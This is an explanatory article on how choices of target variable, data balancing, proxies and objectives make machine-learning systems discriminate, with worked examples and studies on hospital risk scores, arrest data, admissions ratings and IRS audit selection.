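# How Design Choices in Machine Learning Reproduce Social Discrimination

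## How balanced data can still lead to discriminatory decisions

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from recorded examples instead of following one written by a programmer. Employers use the resulting models to rank job applicants, lenders to judge credit risk, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Some of these models work worse for women, ethnic minorities or other groups that have long faced discrimination. Many countries have laws against discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes.

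The choices builders make about what to predict, which inputs to use and how to act on the result can lead a model to disadvantage a group even when its data fully represent that group. A common explanation for discrimination by a model is that its training data contain too few examples of the affected group, and sometimes that is the full explanation.

### From records to decisions

Most of these systems use supervised learning, which starts from a table of past cases. Suppose a firm wants to predict who will do well in a job. Each row of the table is a person the firm once hired. Some columns, called features, hold what the firm knew when that person applied, such as test results and years of experience. Another column holds the target variable, which the model learns to predict, and each person's value in that column is their label. "Does well" is too vague to record, so someone has to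 choose a measure, such as sales or a supervisor's rating.

A training program then searches a large family of possible rules for the one that does best on an objective function, a single number that training raises or lowers. This is typically the average squared gap between prediction and label. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues call the program the trainer and the resulting rule the screener in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019). The trainer uses the data to set each feature's weight, so if left-handed workers did as well as right-handed ones, handedness gets no weight. The builders check the screener on records that the trainer never used.

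The screener gives each new applicant a score, often an estimated probability. The score leads to a decision only when the employer picks a cut-off and hires the people above it.

To judge such a system one compares its decisions with what turned out to be true. Here are 1,000 invented applicants.

| | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 240 | 140 | 380 |
| Rejected | 60 | 560 | 620 |
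| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 30%. The selection rate is the share that the system selects, here 38%. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the firm hired, 240 of 300, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it hired, 140 of 700, or 20%. The positive predictive value is the share of the people hired who were qualified, 240 of 380, or 63%. The true positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to mix up, and much of the argument about fairness depends on the difference between them.

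### Two groups and one test

Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified, and everyone takes the same test. In group A, 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified applicants pass. The test is less accurate for group B, where 60% of qualified applicants and 40% of unqualified applicants pass. So 500 applicants pass in each group, of whom 450 are qualified in A and 300 in B. The employer hires anyone whose test result implies at least a 70% chance of being qualified.

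A group-blind model, which does not use group membership as a feature, pools the passers from both groups. Since 750 of the 1,000 are qualified, the model gives every passer a score of 75%, and the employer hires them all. The employer hires equal numbers from each group, 500, but turns away 10% of the qualified applicants in A (50 of 500) and 40% of those in B (200 of 500).

Adding group membership makes the model a better predictor. It now estimates a 90% chance for passers from A and a 60% chance for passers from B, and both figures are correct. With the cut-off at 70%, the employer hires 500 people from A and nobody from B.

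The sample does not cause the problem in either case, since another 100,000 applicants from B would only make the 60% estimate more precise. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) makes this point more generally. It splits a model's error in each group into bias (systematic error in the fitted rule), variance (error from the chance makeup of the sample) and noise (what the features leave undetermined). In the example, even the best possible guess is wrong for 10% of A and 40% of B. When noise differs between groups like this, no model can eliminate the expected gap in error without more information or extra bias or variance. The direct remedy is to measure something else about applicants from B. The employer could also move the cut-off to 55%. Even the group-aware model would then lead it to hire all 1,000 passers, 250 of whom would be unqualified.

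### What "balanced" can mean

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, distinguish several practices that all go by the name of balancing. Builders can make each label equally common, or each group equally common. Or they can balance jointly, so that label and group become statistically independent. Joint balancing gives each record the weight

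P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

where Y is the label and Z the group, so that a combination rarer than chance would make it counts for more. Dropping records from common combinations has a similar effect.

The test example is balanced in all these senses. Each combination of group and label contains 500 people, so every weight equals 1 and joint balancing changes nothing.

When label and group are correlated in the data, the kind of balancing matters a lot. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful, after adding one of two nonsense endings to common words so that the ending correlated with the label. Balancing only the labels left an error-rate gap of 0.54 between reviews with different endings. Balancing labels and endings jointly cut the gap to 0.06, though both models were poor, with accuracy under 60% on data where ending and label were unrelated.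 In other experiments, joint balancing failed because a second factor, which it did not cover, also correlated with the label.

According to *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025), equal numbers of people per ethnic group do not make a face recognition dataset balanced. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) found that skin-lesion image classification was more accurate for younger patients, regardless of the age mix of the training data.

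### Is bias a data problem?

In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognizable image of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He said the tool had learned from mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. He and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, then argued bitterly in public.

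Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, responds to LeCun with cases in which there was no faulty dataset to repair. One autumn, Toronto-area school boards used an accurate list of names to assign pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. In Britain, an algorithm assigned school-leaving grades after the government cancelled exams. It had every school's exam history, but it could not give a top grade to a pupil whose school had never produced one.

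Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, points out that resampling or reweighting data only works if the builders know in advance which attributes cause the problem and have complete labels for those attributes and their proxies. With images, text or video, they seldom do. The builders must also choose an architecture, an objective function and a training time. These choices are known to affect overall accuracy, and Hooker argues that they also affect how errors are distributed across groups. Compressing a model to run on less hardware reduces accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones, and so does adding noise to protect privacy. Networks also learn rare patterns late, so stopping training early hurts the same groups.

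Most of this evidence concerns groups that are scarce in the data. It shows design choices making a data problem worse, and Hooker likewise calls the overall harm a product of the two. It does not cover the test example, in which no group is scarce.

The dispute is also partly about what "data" means. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) uses "data generation" to cover defining the population and deciding which labels to measure and how. Anyone who counts those decisions as data can agree with both LeCun and most of his critics. Identifying which faults cause the harm is more useful than settling the definition.

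Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested this directly. They altered the training data from seven public datasets in controlled ways and measured the results on unaltered test data. They created under-representation by deleting up to all members of the disadvantaged group. They created label bias by switching a share of that group's favorable labels (those that bring a loan, a lighter penalty or medical attention) to unfavorable ones. They also measured how well a second model could recover the protected attribute from the other inputs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten training runs.

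| Dataset (attribute) | Data as found | Group deleted | 20% of labels switched | All labels switched | Attribute recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, income (sex) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult, income (marital status) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Compas, reoffending (race) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime, local crime rates (race) | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
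| Folktables, employment (race) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German, credit (age) | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH, chest X-rays (sex) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin conditions (skin type) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Deleting the whole group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. On the income data, changing a fifth of the women's favorable labels to unfavorable did as much harm as deleting all the women's records.

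The test example suggests why deletion had so little effect. Trained on A alone, the group-blind model gives everyone who passes the test a score of 90%. The employer still hires 500 people from each group and misses 40% of the qualified applicants in B.

Label bias did the most harm where the other inputs revealed the protected attribute. On Compas and Folktables, where they reveal it only weakly, even switching every favorable label produced no significant change. In the hiring example, if a fifth of B's qualified applicants are recorded as unqualified, the share of passers with a "qualified" label drops from 75% to 69%, just under the cut-off. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the employer rejects A's passers along with B's, and the gap disappears because both groups are worse off. If it can, the employer keeps hiring A's passers but not B's. Ceccon and colleagues similarly found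 that when the stand-ins for the protected attribute were weak, the advantaged group's true positive rate fell as well.

They also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, it may be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training altogether. The evidence for this is thin, because although the gap shrank in six of the eight comparisons, five of those reductions were smaller than the spread between runs. They warn against using the study as an excuse to stop collecting data on vulnerable groups, and would use scarce data for testing first. But test records normally carry the same faulty labels as the training records, and when they do, testing does not reveal label bias at all.

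A group's share of the data may still matter. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) hypothesizes that the effect of this share depends on how separable the groups are in the model's internal representation of the data. The paper gives a proof under certain assumptions and reports experiments on several datasets.

### Dividing up a disparity

Ceccon and colleagues classify a bad label as a data problem, while Kleinberg and colleagues classify it as a design problem. Kleinberg and colleagues also give an exact formula for splitting a disparity into the part due to the builders' choices and the part due to existing differences.

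Let x be everything there is to know about an applicant and f(x) that person's real productivity. The builders record some other measure of performance, g(x). They keep only part of the information, r(x), and so need a function h that predicts performance from r(x). From limited training data they get an estimate of it, t. Write D(v) for the average of v in the advantaged group minus its average in the disadvantaged group. The gap in average scores is then

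D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)],

where t∘r means "apply r, then t". D(f) is structural disadvantage, the difference that exists before anyone builds a model. The brackets hold, in order, what the choice of outcome adds, what the choice of candidate predictors adds and what the training procedure adds.

One example is a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work. Men and women might enter equal amounts of data, which makes the true gap in output, D(f), 0. But men might log more hours because they have fewer responsibilities at home. With invented numbers on a 100-point scale, measuring output by hours might create a gap of 6 points. A poor set of inputs might add 2 points, and a training sample with few women might add 1. The choice of outcome would then account for 6 of the 9 points.

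The equation is true by algebra, since the intermediate terms cancel, but it is harder to use because nobody has recorded f. It also covers only average scores, not the cut-off later applied to individual scores to decide who is hired. In the two-group test example, both groups average 50% under either model, so every term is zero, yet no one from group B is hired under the group-aware model.

Kleinberg and colleagues also hold that once the builders have chosen the outcome, the inputs and the training data, the screener follows more or less mechanically. Hooker's cases of compression and early stopping are evidence against this, and suggest that how a model is trained and compressed deserves more attention than Kleinberg and colleagues give it.

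### Three uses of the word "proxy"

Writers on this subject use "proxy" for three different things, and each calls for a different response.

An imputed attribute is a protected attribute guessed from other data, such as name and address, usually to measure disparities. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* describes practitioners who infer people's protected categories from "proxy information".

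Ceccon and colleagues define a proxy feature as an input that carries information about a protected attribute. Surnames, for example, carry information about ethnicity. Stinson calculates from US census data that 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. Including surnames in a hiring model's data can therefore give the model information about ethnicity, but an auditor can also use them to estimate how the model treats each ethnic group.

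A proxy target is a target variable that stands in for something nobody recorded. For example, hours at work can stand in for output. YouTube optimized its recommendations for engagement, meaning clicks and watch time, which Stinson says might once have seemed a reasonable proxy for user satisfaction. Removing inputs does not fix a proxy target, because the model still predicts the wrong quantity from the remaining inputs.

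## Choosing what the model predicts

A hospital may want to give extra help to its sickest patients, and a firm may want to hire the best applicants, but databases don't directly record who is sickest or best. Problem formulation means turning such an aim into something a model can predict. The result is usually a proxy target, such as medical spending in place of illness or a manager's rating in place of job performance.

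Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the term label bias for cases where records measure the true outcome with error. Purely random error is fairly harmless. Discrimination arises when the error differs by group, so that the same label means different things depending on a person's group.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, a model trained on lateness will score them lower even if they do the job better. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes a similar problem at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to catch benefit fraud. Fraud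 requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccurate claims as its measure, which included honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with claimants' age and disability.

For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose what a model predicts. Most started from the data they already had and looked for a variable they could use as a target. They weighed its validity (whether it measures what they care about) against accuracy, simplicity, cost and ease of reuse elsewhere, and often compromised on validity. Several required a minimum accuracy. One went ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Validity has no such single number. Another interviewee, working on university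 admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had done so. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these habits are, but a team that works this way can easily choose a target that is easy to predict but does not measure what the team cares about.

### Equal illness, unequal spending

Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but doctors and hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on group A and $750 on group B. A program offers extra care to anyone whose predicted spending reaches $6,000, and the model predicts every patient's spending exactly. Patients in A qualify with six conditions but patients in B need eight, so someone in B with seven conditions gets no extra care, while a healthier person in A with six does.

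More data or equal numbers from each group would not help, because the predictor already makes no errors. At a score of s dollars, patients in A have s/1,000 conditions and patients in B have s/750, which is a third more. If the hospital predicted the number of conditions instead, it could admit patients from both groups at six, but patients with equal scores would then have unequal spending. Because equal scores cannot mean both equal spending and equal illness across the groups, the hospital has to choose which one the score should represent.

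### The hospital algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in a commercial algorithm that affected millions of American patients. Their article, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, is reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to people with complex illnesses. Outsiders can seldom see what a company trained its model to predict, but these researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target variable, as well as data on the patients' later health.

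The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether to enroll them.

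At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia. The researchers calculated from earlier studies that the difference in blood sugar control alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

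The algorithm's scores were, however, calibrated for cost, meaning that the same score implied about the same spending in either group. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The scores were not calibrated for illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible causes, including obstacles such as transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Their data do not separate these causes.

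Comparing selection rates would not have exposed the fault. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm might even have seemed to favor them. But they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. To estimate who would be selected if equally sick patients were treated equally, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

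### One dataset, three targets

The researchers then trained three models of their own on a random two-thirds of the data. All three had the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the target variable. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the patients in the remaining third whose scores were above each model's 97th percentile.

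| Target variable | Share of total costs captured | Share of avoidable costs captured | Share of active chronic conditions captured | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group, while the share of total costs the group accounted for fell by 4.4 percentage points. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, so a team that checked only accuracy would have had little warning that the choice of target affected the group's racial makeup so much.

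The 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no hospital knows when it enrolls them. The 46.5% measures how far the scores were from need and is not an estimate of what a better model would achieve.

Doctors could have corrected for the bias in the scores but mostly did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the article reports a P value of 0.83, so chance could easily explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%, and choosing by predicted health alone, ignoring the cost score, would have given 29.2%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redress a small part of the bias, which seems overstated given that P value. Doctors'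 choices were limited, though, because eligibility also depended on matters such as the patient's clinic and insurance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the sample, inputs and training process but having the model predict an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, instead of cost alone. Refitting the model to existing records in this way cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, though this test did not change who received care. The researchers and the company then began working on better health measures for a future version.

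### Was cost a legitimate aim?

The developers had reasons to predict cost. The programs exist partly to save money, and insurance claims record spending well. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. For a health system whose stated goal is to find its most expensive patients, the algorithm worked about equally well for both groups.

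But the algorithm's stated goal was to identify complex health needs, and a hospital that tells doctors a score measures need cannot defend it as a measure of spending. Even on financial grounds, total cost was a questionable target. Care management saves money by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital concerned only with money should therefore focus on avoidable costs. The model trained on avoidable costs captured more of them than the total-cost model did (21.5% against 18.7%), and Black patients made up 21.0% of its top group, compared with 14.1% of the total-cost model's. On these data, part of the racial disparity came from predicting total costs rather than avoidable ones.

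The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Ceccon and colleagues note that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis in medical data. If Black patients' illnesses more often go unrecorded, the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than one condition. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the program, which is what the hospital wants to know and which depends on what would happen to the patient with and without it. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. But some patients may be so ill that a coordinating nurse can do little for them, and selecting patients by a better measure of illness would still put them first.

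### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the models behind them predict another arrest or conviction. Police never find out about many crimes and make no arrest in many others. The usual worry is that police arrest Black people more readily than White people for the same conduct. There is ample evidence of this for drug and traffic offenses, where police go looking for violations. Many researchers have therefore preferred arrests for violent crime as a less biased measure.

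*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested that preference on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016. Each involved one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White. Police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% of White offenders against 44% of Black offenders) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for rape (27% against 25%).

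Suppose that half the people in each group commit one more violent offense after release. At the overall rates, police would rearrest 28% of the White group and 21% of the Black group. A model trained on those arrests would rate the Black group as safer, although the two groups behave identically. A model trained on drug arrests would tend to make the opposite error. A target that counts any new arrest combines both errors, and the direction of the net error depends on the offenses involved and on where people live.

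Location explains much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White violent offenders. In Memphis, where 89% of the recorded simple-assault offenders were Black, 26% of these offenses led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, 57% of the offenders were Black and the arrest rate was 54%. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates may be low in places with many Black offenders because police put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or because residents with a history of bad treatment by police are less willing to help them. The data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. They also omit every crime that never reached the police, and they count most Hispanic people as White.

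Arrests are harder to fix as a target than medical spending. The hospital could use diagnoses and blood tests from its own records instead, but a court has no record of unreported offenses. The court can still choose which arrests to count and describe the score as a risk of arrest. The problem gets worse if police use the predictions to decide where to patrol, because the predictions then affect the next round of arrest data.

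### Past ratings as a stand-in for performance

Hiring models often learn from supervisors' ratings or earlier hiring decisions, where the measurement error comes from human judgment. If supervisors marked women down, a model that reproduces their ratings perfectly will also mark them down.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) show how a model inherits bias in its labels. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's program in public policy, each with an admissions score from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as correct. They created biased labels by raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same average amount. They trained models on these labels using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. The models did not receive gender as a separate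 input.

To measure the bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and compared the predictions. In their setup the average difference between the two versions is

bias = bias₀ + 2b × d,

where bias₀ is the difference when the labels are correct, and d is how much more likely the male version looks to come from a man, judging by the embedding alone. They estimated d at 0.91. So if b is 1 point, the model passes on about 1.8 points of the 2-point gap in the labels. When b reached 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20% of applicants, and the correct scores of those selected had fallen as well.

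The researchers also tried different inputs. They worked with admissions staff to draw up 396 criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Models using only these criteria showed almost no bias between the male and female versions. They predicted the biased labels less accurately than the embedding models did, but predicted the correct scores more accurately. A builder who has only the biased labels could not measure accuracy on the correct scores, and would mistakenly choose an embedding model.

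The remedy has limits. In another test, the researchers made the labels favor economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. The criteria included a student's major, so the model learned the unjustified preference and the quality of the selected class fell. Because the researchers added the bias to the admissions scores themselves, the study shows what happens when a model learns from biased ratings, but not how biased workplace ratings are.

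A model can be skewed even when its labels are correct. Isley and colleagues point out that this can happen if the inputs leave out something relevant to the job that is correlated with gender. Their own embedding model was biased against men by 0.64 points before they altered any label. Amazon's experimental hiring tool penalized résumés that contained the word "women's", and most accounts blame past hiring decisions. Missing inputs can also cause such a penalty, so builders who see one need to examine both the target and the inputs before deciding which to fix.

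### How to test a target

The hospital study suggests a procedure that a builder can follow before committing to a target.

1. Write down the ideal target, then list the recorded variables that could stand in for it. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) recommends settling what an ideal algorithm would tell the decision-maker before anyone touches the data. Otherwise the most convenient column tends to become the aim.
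2. Train a model on each candidate, with the same people, inputs and method, so that any difference in the results comes from the target.
3. Apply the cut-off or the number of places that the real program will have, and compare who gets selected. Average scores can look alike while the selected groups differ.
4. Check each model against outcomes that were not used to train it, such as blood tests for a model of spending. At the same score, and especially near the cut-off, people from different groups should have about the same outcome.

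The last step matters most. In the spending example, the flawless predictor passes every test against spending but fails when checked against the number of conditions patients have. This step is also the hardest because it requires an outcome closer to the true aim than the target is. The sample need not be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a method for comparing targets, and applies it to the same three health targets using 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. The sample was balanced by race, and the distortion in the cost labels was still detectable.

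Coston proposes a test for a different fault, in which the model predicts something it should not, such as race, at least as accurately as its intended outcome. The test adjusts the model's scores separately for each outcome, measures the prediction errors, and checks whether the errors for the forbidden outcome are reliably larger. Coston applied it to a model that used admission test scores and college grades to predict law students' first-year grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. Its scores correlated at 0.39 with race but only 0.22 with first-year grades. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small, and 93% of these students were White. A pass can also mislead if the intended outcome is a poor proxy. The flawless spending predictor, for example, would pass easily because it predicts group membership only roughly.

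When no better target exists, it can help to give the model less information, contrary to the usual advice to include everything available. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person probably committed fewer offenses, because offenses there are more likely to lead to arrest. But a model that knows the neighborhood predicts more future arrests for that person, so anyone who reads the prediction as a risk of offending will wrongly conclude that this person is the riskier of the two. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models in which the extra input has a linear effect. If, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the extra input is positively correlated with the proxy target and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out makes predictions of the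 true outcome at least as accurate.

They tried the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, with future cost as the target. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every program size they examined, the smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients. They could check this because the hospital data include illness as well as cost. For arrests, they had to simulate true offending, and whether the model should include the neighborhood depended on what they assumed about that offending.

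## Choosing what the model is rewarded for

After builders have decided what to measure, they can still use the same records to train models for different objectives. For example, a tax agency that wants to recover unpaid tax can use the results of earlier audits to train a model to estimate either the chance that a return is wrong or the amount missing. It can then rank returns with or without accounting for what each audit costs. These choices affect who gets audited.

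Here are two invented taxpayers.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of owing more tax | 90% | 30% |
| Amount owed, if any | $500 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount | $450 | $6,000 |
| Cost of an audit | $20 | $5,000 |
| Expected return per dollar spent | $22.50 | $1.20 |

An agency that ranks people by the chance of finding something audits X first. If it ranks them by expected amount, it audits Y first, and if it ranks them by return per dollar, it audits X first again. A sensible reason to rank by return per dollar is that the $5,000 cost of auditing Y would pay for 250 audits of people like X, which together have an expected yield of $112,500. But if people like X mostly have low incomes and people like Y have high ones, the choice of objective determines which income group gets audited, even with the same data.

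### Auditing by probability or by amount

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared these objectives on real tax returns from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers line by line for research, and the study used 71,900 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. Ordinary audits reveal errors only on returns the agency already suspected, so they would have been a poor substitute. The researchers counted a return as misreported if it understated the tax due by more than $200. They then used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers for audit, or about 1.1 million people.

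The random audits showed that misreporting becomes more common as income rises, and that the average amount misreported is largest in the top tenth of earners. Yet in 2014 the IRS's ordinary audit rate was higher for the lowest earners than for any other group except people earning nearly $1 million.

One possible explanation was that the IRS used crude models. Its traditional method resembles linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted features to separate misreported returns from correct ones. The researchers compared this with two more flexible methods: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They also added fairness constraints to the random forest, treating each tenth of the income distribution as a group.

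| Model and what it ranks by | Tax found ($ billion) | Audits of compliant taxpayers | Cost of audits ($ billion) | Where the audits fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, probability | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 | Rising with income |
| Gradient boosting, probability | 4.05 | 4.2% | 0.08 | Mostly middle incomes |
| Random forest, probability | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 | Lower-middle and middle incomes, none in the top fifth |
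| The same, trained for equal audit rates | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 | Still uneven |
| The same, trained for equal true positive rates | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 | Somewhat higher incomes, few at the top |
| The same, trained for equal true and false positive rates | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 | Somewhat higher incomes, few at the top |
| The same, with audit rates that may not fall as income rises | 3.00 | 4.0% | 0.10 | Even from the fourth tenth upward |
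| Random forest, amount | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 | Rising with income |
| Gradient boosting, amount | 10.20 | 20.0% | 0.50 | Rising with income |

The flexible classifiers did better at their task, since far fewer of their audits reached compliant taxpayers. But they found less money than the simple model and moved audits away from high earners. Black and colleagues suggest that errors on lower-income returns may be easier to predict. A better classifier finds more near-certain cases, and because only 0.644% of taxpayers can be audited, these cases fill the list ahead of a rich taxpayer with a 30% chance of owing a large sum.

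The standard fairness constraints did little to fix this and cost a lot of revenue. Requiring equal true positive rates across income groups reduced the tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion. Part of the problem is that the constraints apply to the model's predictions for all taxpayers, while the IRS audits only those at the very top of the ranking. The model trained for equal audit rates, for example, satisfied its constraint over the whole population but violated it among the few people selected. Constraining the final list directly cost much less revenue. A rule that audit rates may not fall as income rises cost only $50 million, although the model met it by auditing all the upper income groups at the same rate.

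Predicting the amount instead of the probability more than tripled the random forest's revenue and shifted audits toward high earners without any fairness constraint. A hypothetical oracle that knew in advance what every audit would find would recover $29.4 billion. The random forest that predicted amounts chose 23% of the taxpayers the oracle would choose, compared with 9% for the linear model and almost none for the flexible classifiers.

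This change leads to more audits of compliant taxpayers. At 1.1 million audits, a rate of 23.3% means about 262,000 such audits, compared with 39,000 under the classifier. An agency that cares most about leaving honest people alone therefore has a reason to rank by probability. The random audits miss some evasion by high earners, so auditing high earners would probably bring in more money than estimated here.

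### Return on audit spending

The audits selected by the amount-predicting models cost $500 million, while the IRS spent about $125 million a year on audits in this period by the same measure. Auditing a taxpayer in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, because examiners often meet wealthy taxpayers in person but write letters to poorer ones.

Black and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed number of audits with a fixed budget of $125 million. When the random forest that predicted amounts ranked returns without factoring in audit costs, it found $2.2 billion, less than the $3.7 billion found by the random forest that ranked by probability. When the amount-predicting model instead ranked returns by predicted amount per dollar of audit cost, it found $21.1 billion, and almost all the taxpayers it selected had low incomes. The other models selected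 much the same people once their rankings included cost.

Black and colleagues warn that a narrow focus on return can undermine vertical equity, the principle that a tax system should differentiate appropriately between people with different incomes. They suggest that a larger budget could bring both more revenue and a fairer distribution of audits. This is harder to argue than they acknowledge, because in their own figures ranking by return found twice as much tax as ranking by amount while spending a quarter as much.

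There are good reasons to doubt the $21.1 billion, though. The simulation's costs come from ordinary audits, many of which consist of a letter about one item, but its revenue comes from research audits that examined nearly everything on the return. A letter about one item would not uncover all of that revenue. The costs also leave out the taxpayer's time and the hardship of waiting for a refund that the IRS has frozen.

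The low cost of these audits is partly a policy choice. The IRS audits poorer taxpayers mainly by mail and treats silence as an admission that the claim was wrong. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of a tax credit for low earners, in which up to 75% of the audits went against the taxpayer because of a missing reply, an undeliverable letter or an insufficient answer. A model that maximizes return under these rules is more likely to select people for audit who are unlikely to defend themselves.

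### Race-blind selection and unequal audits

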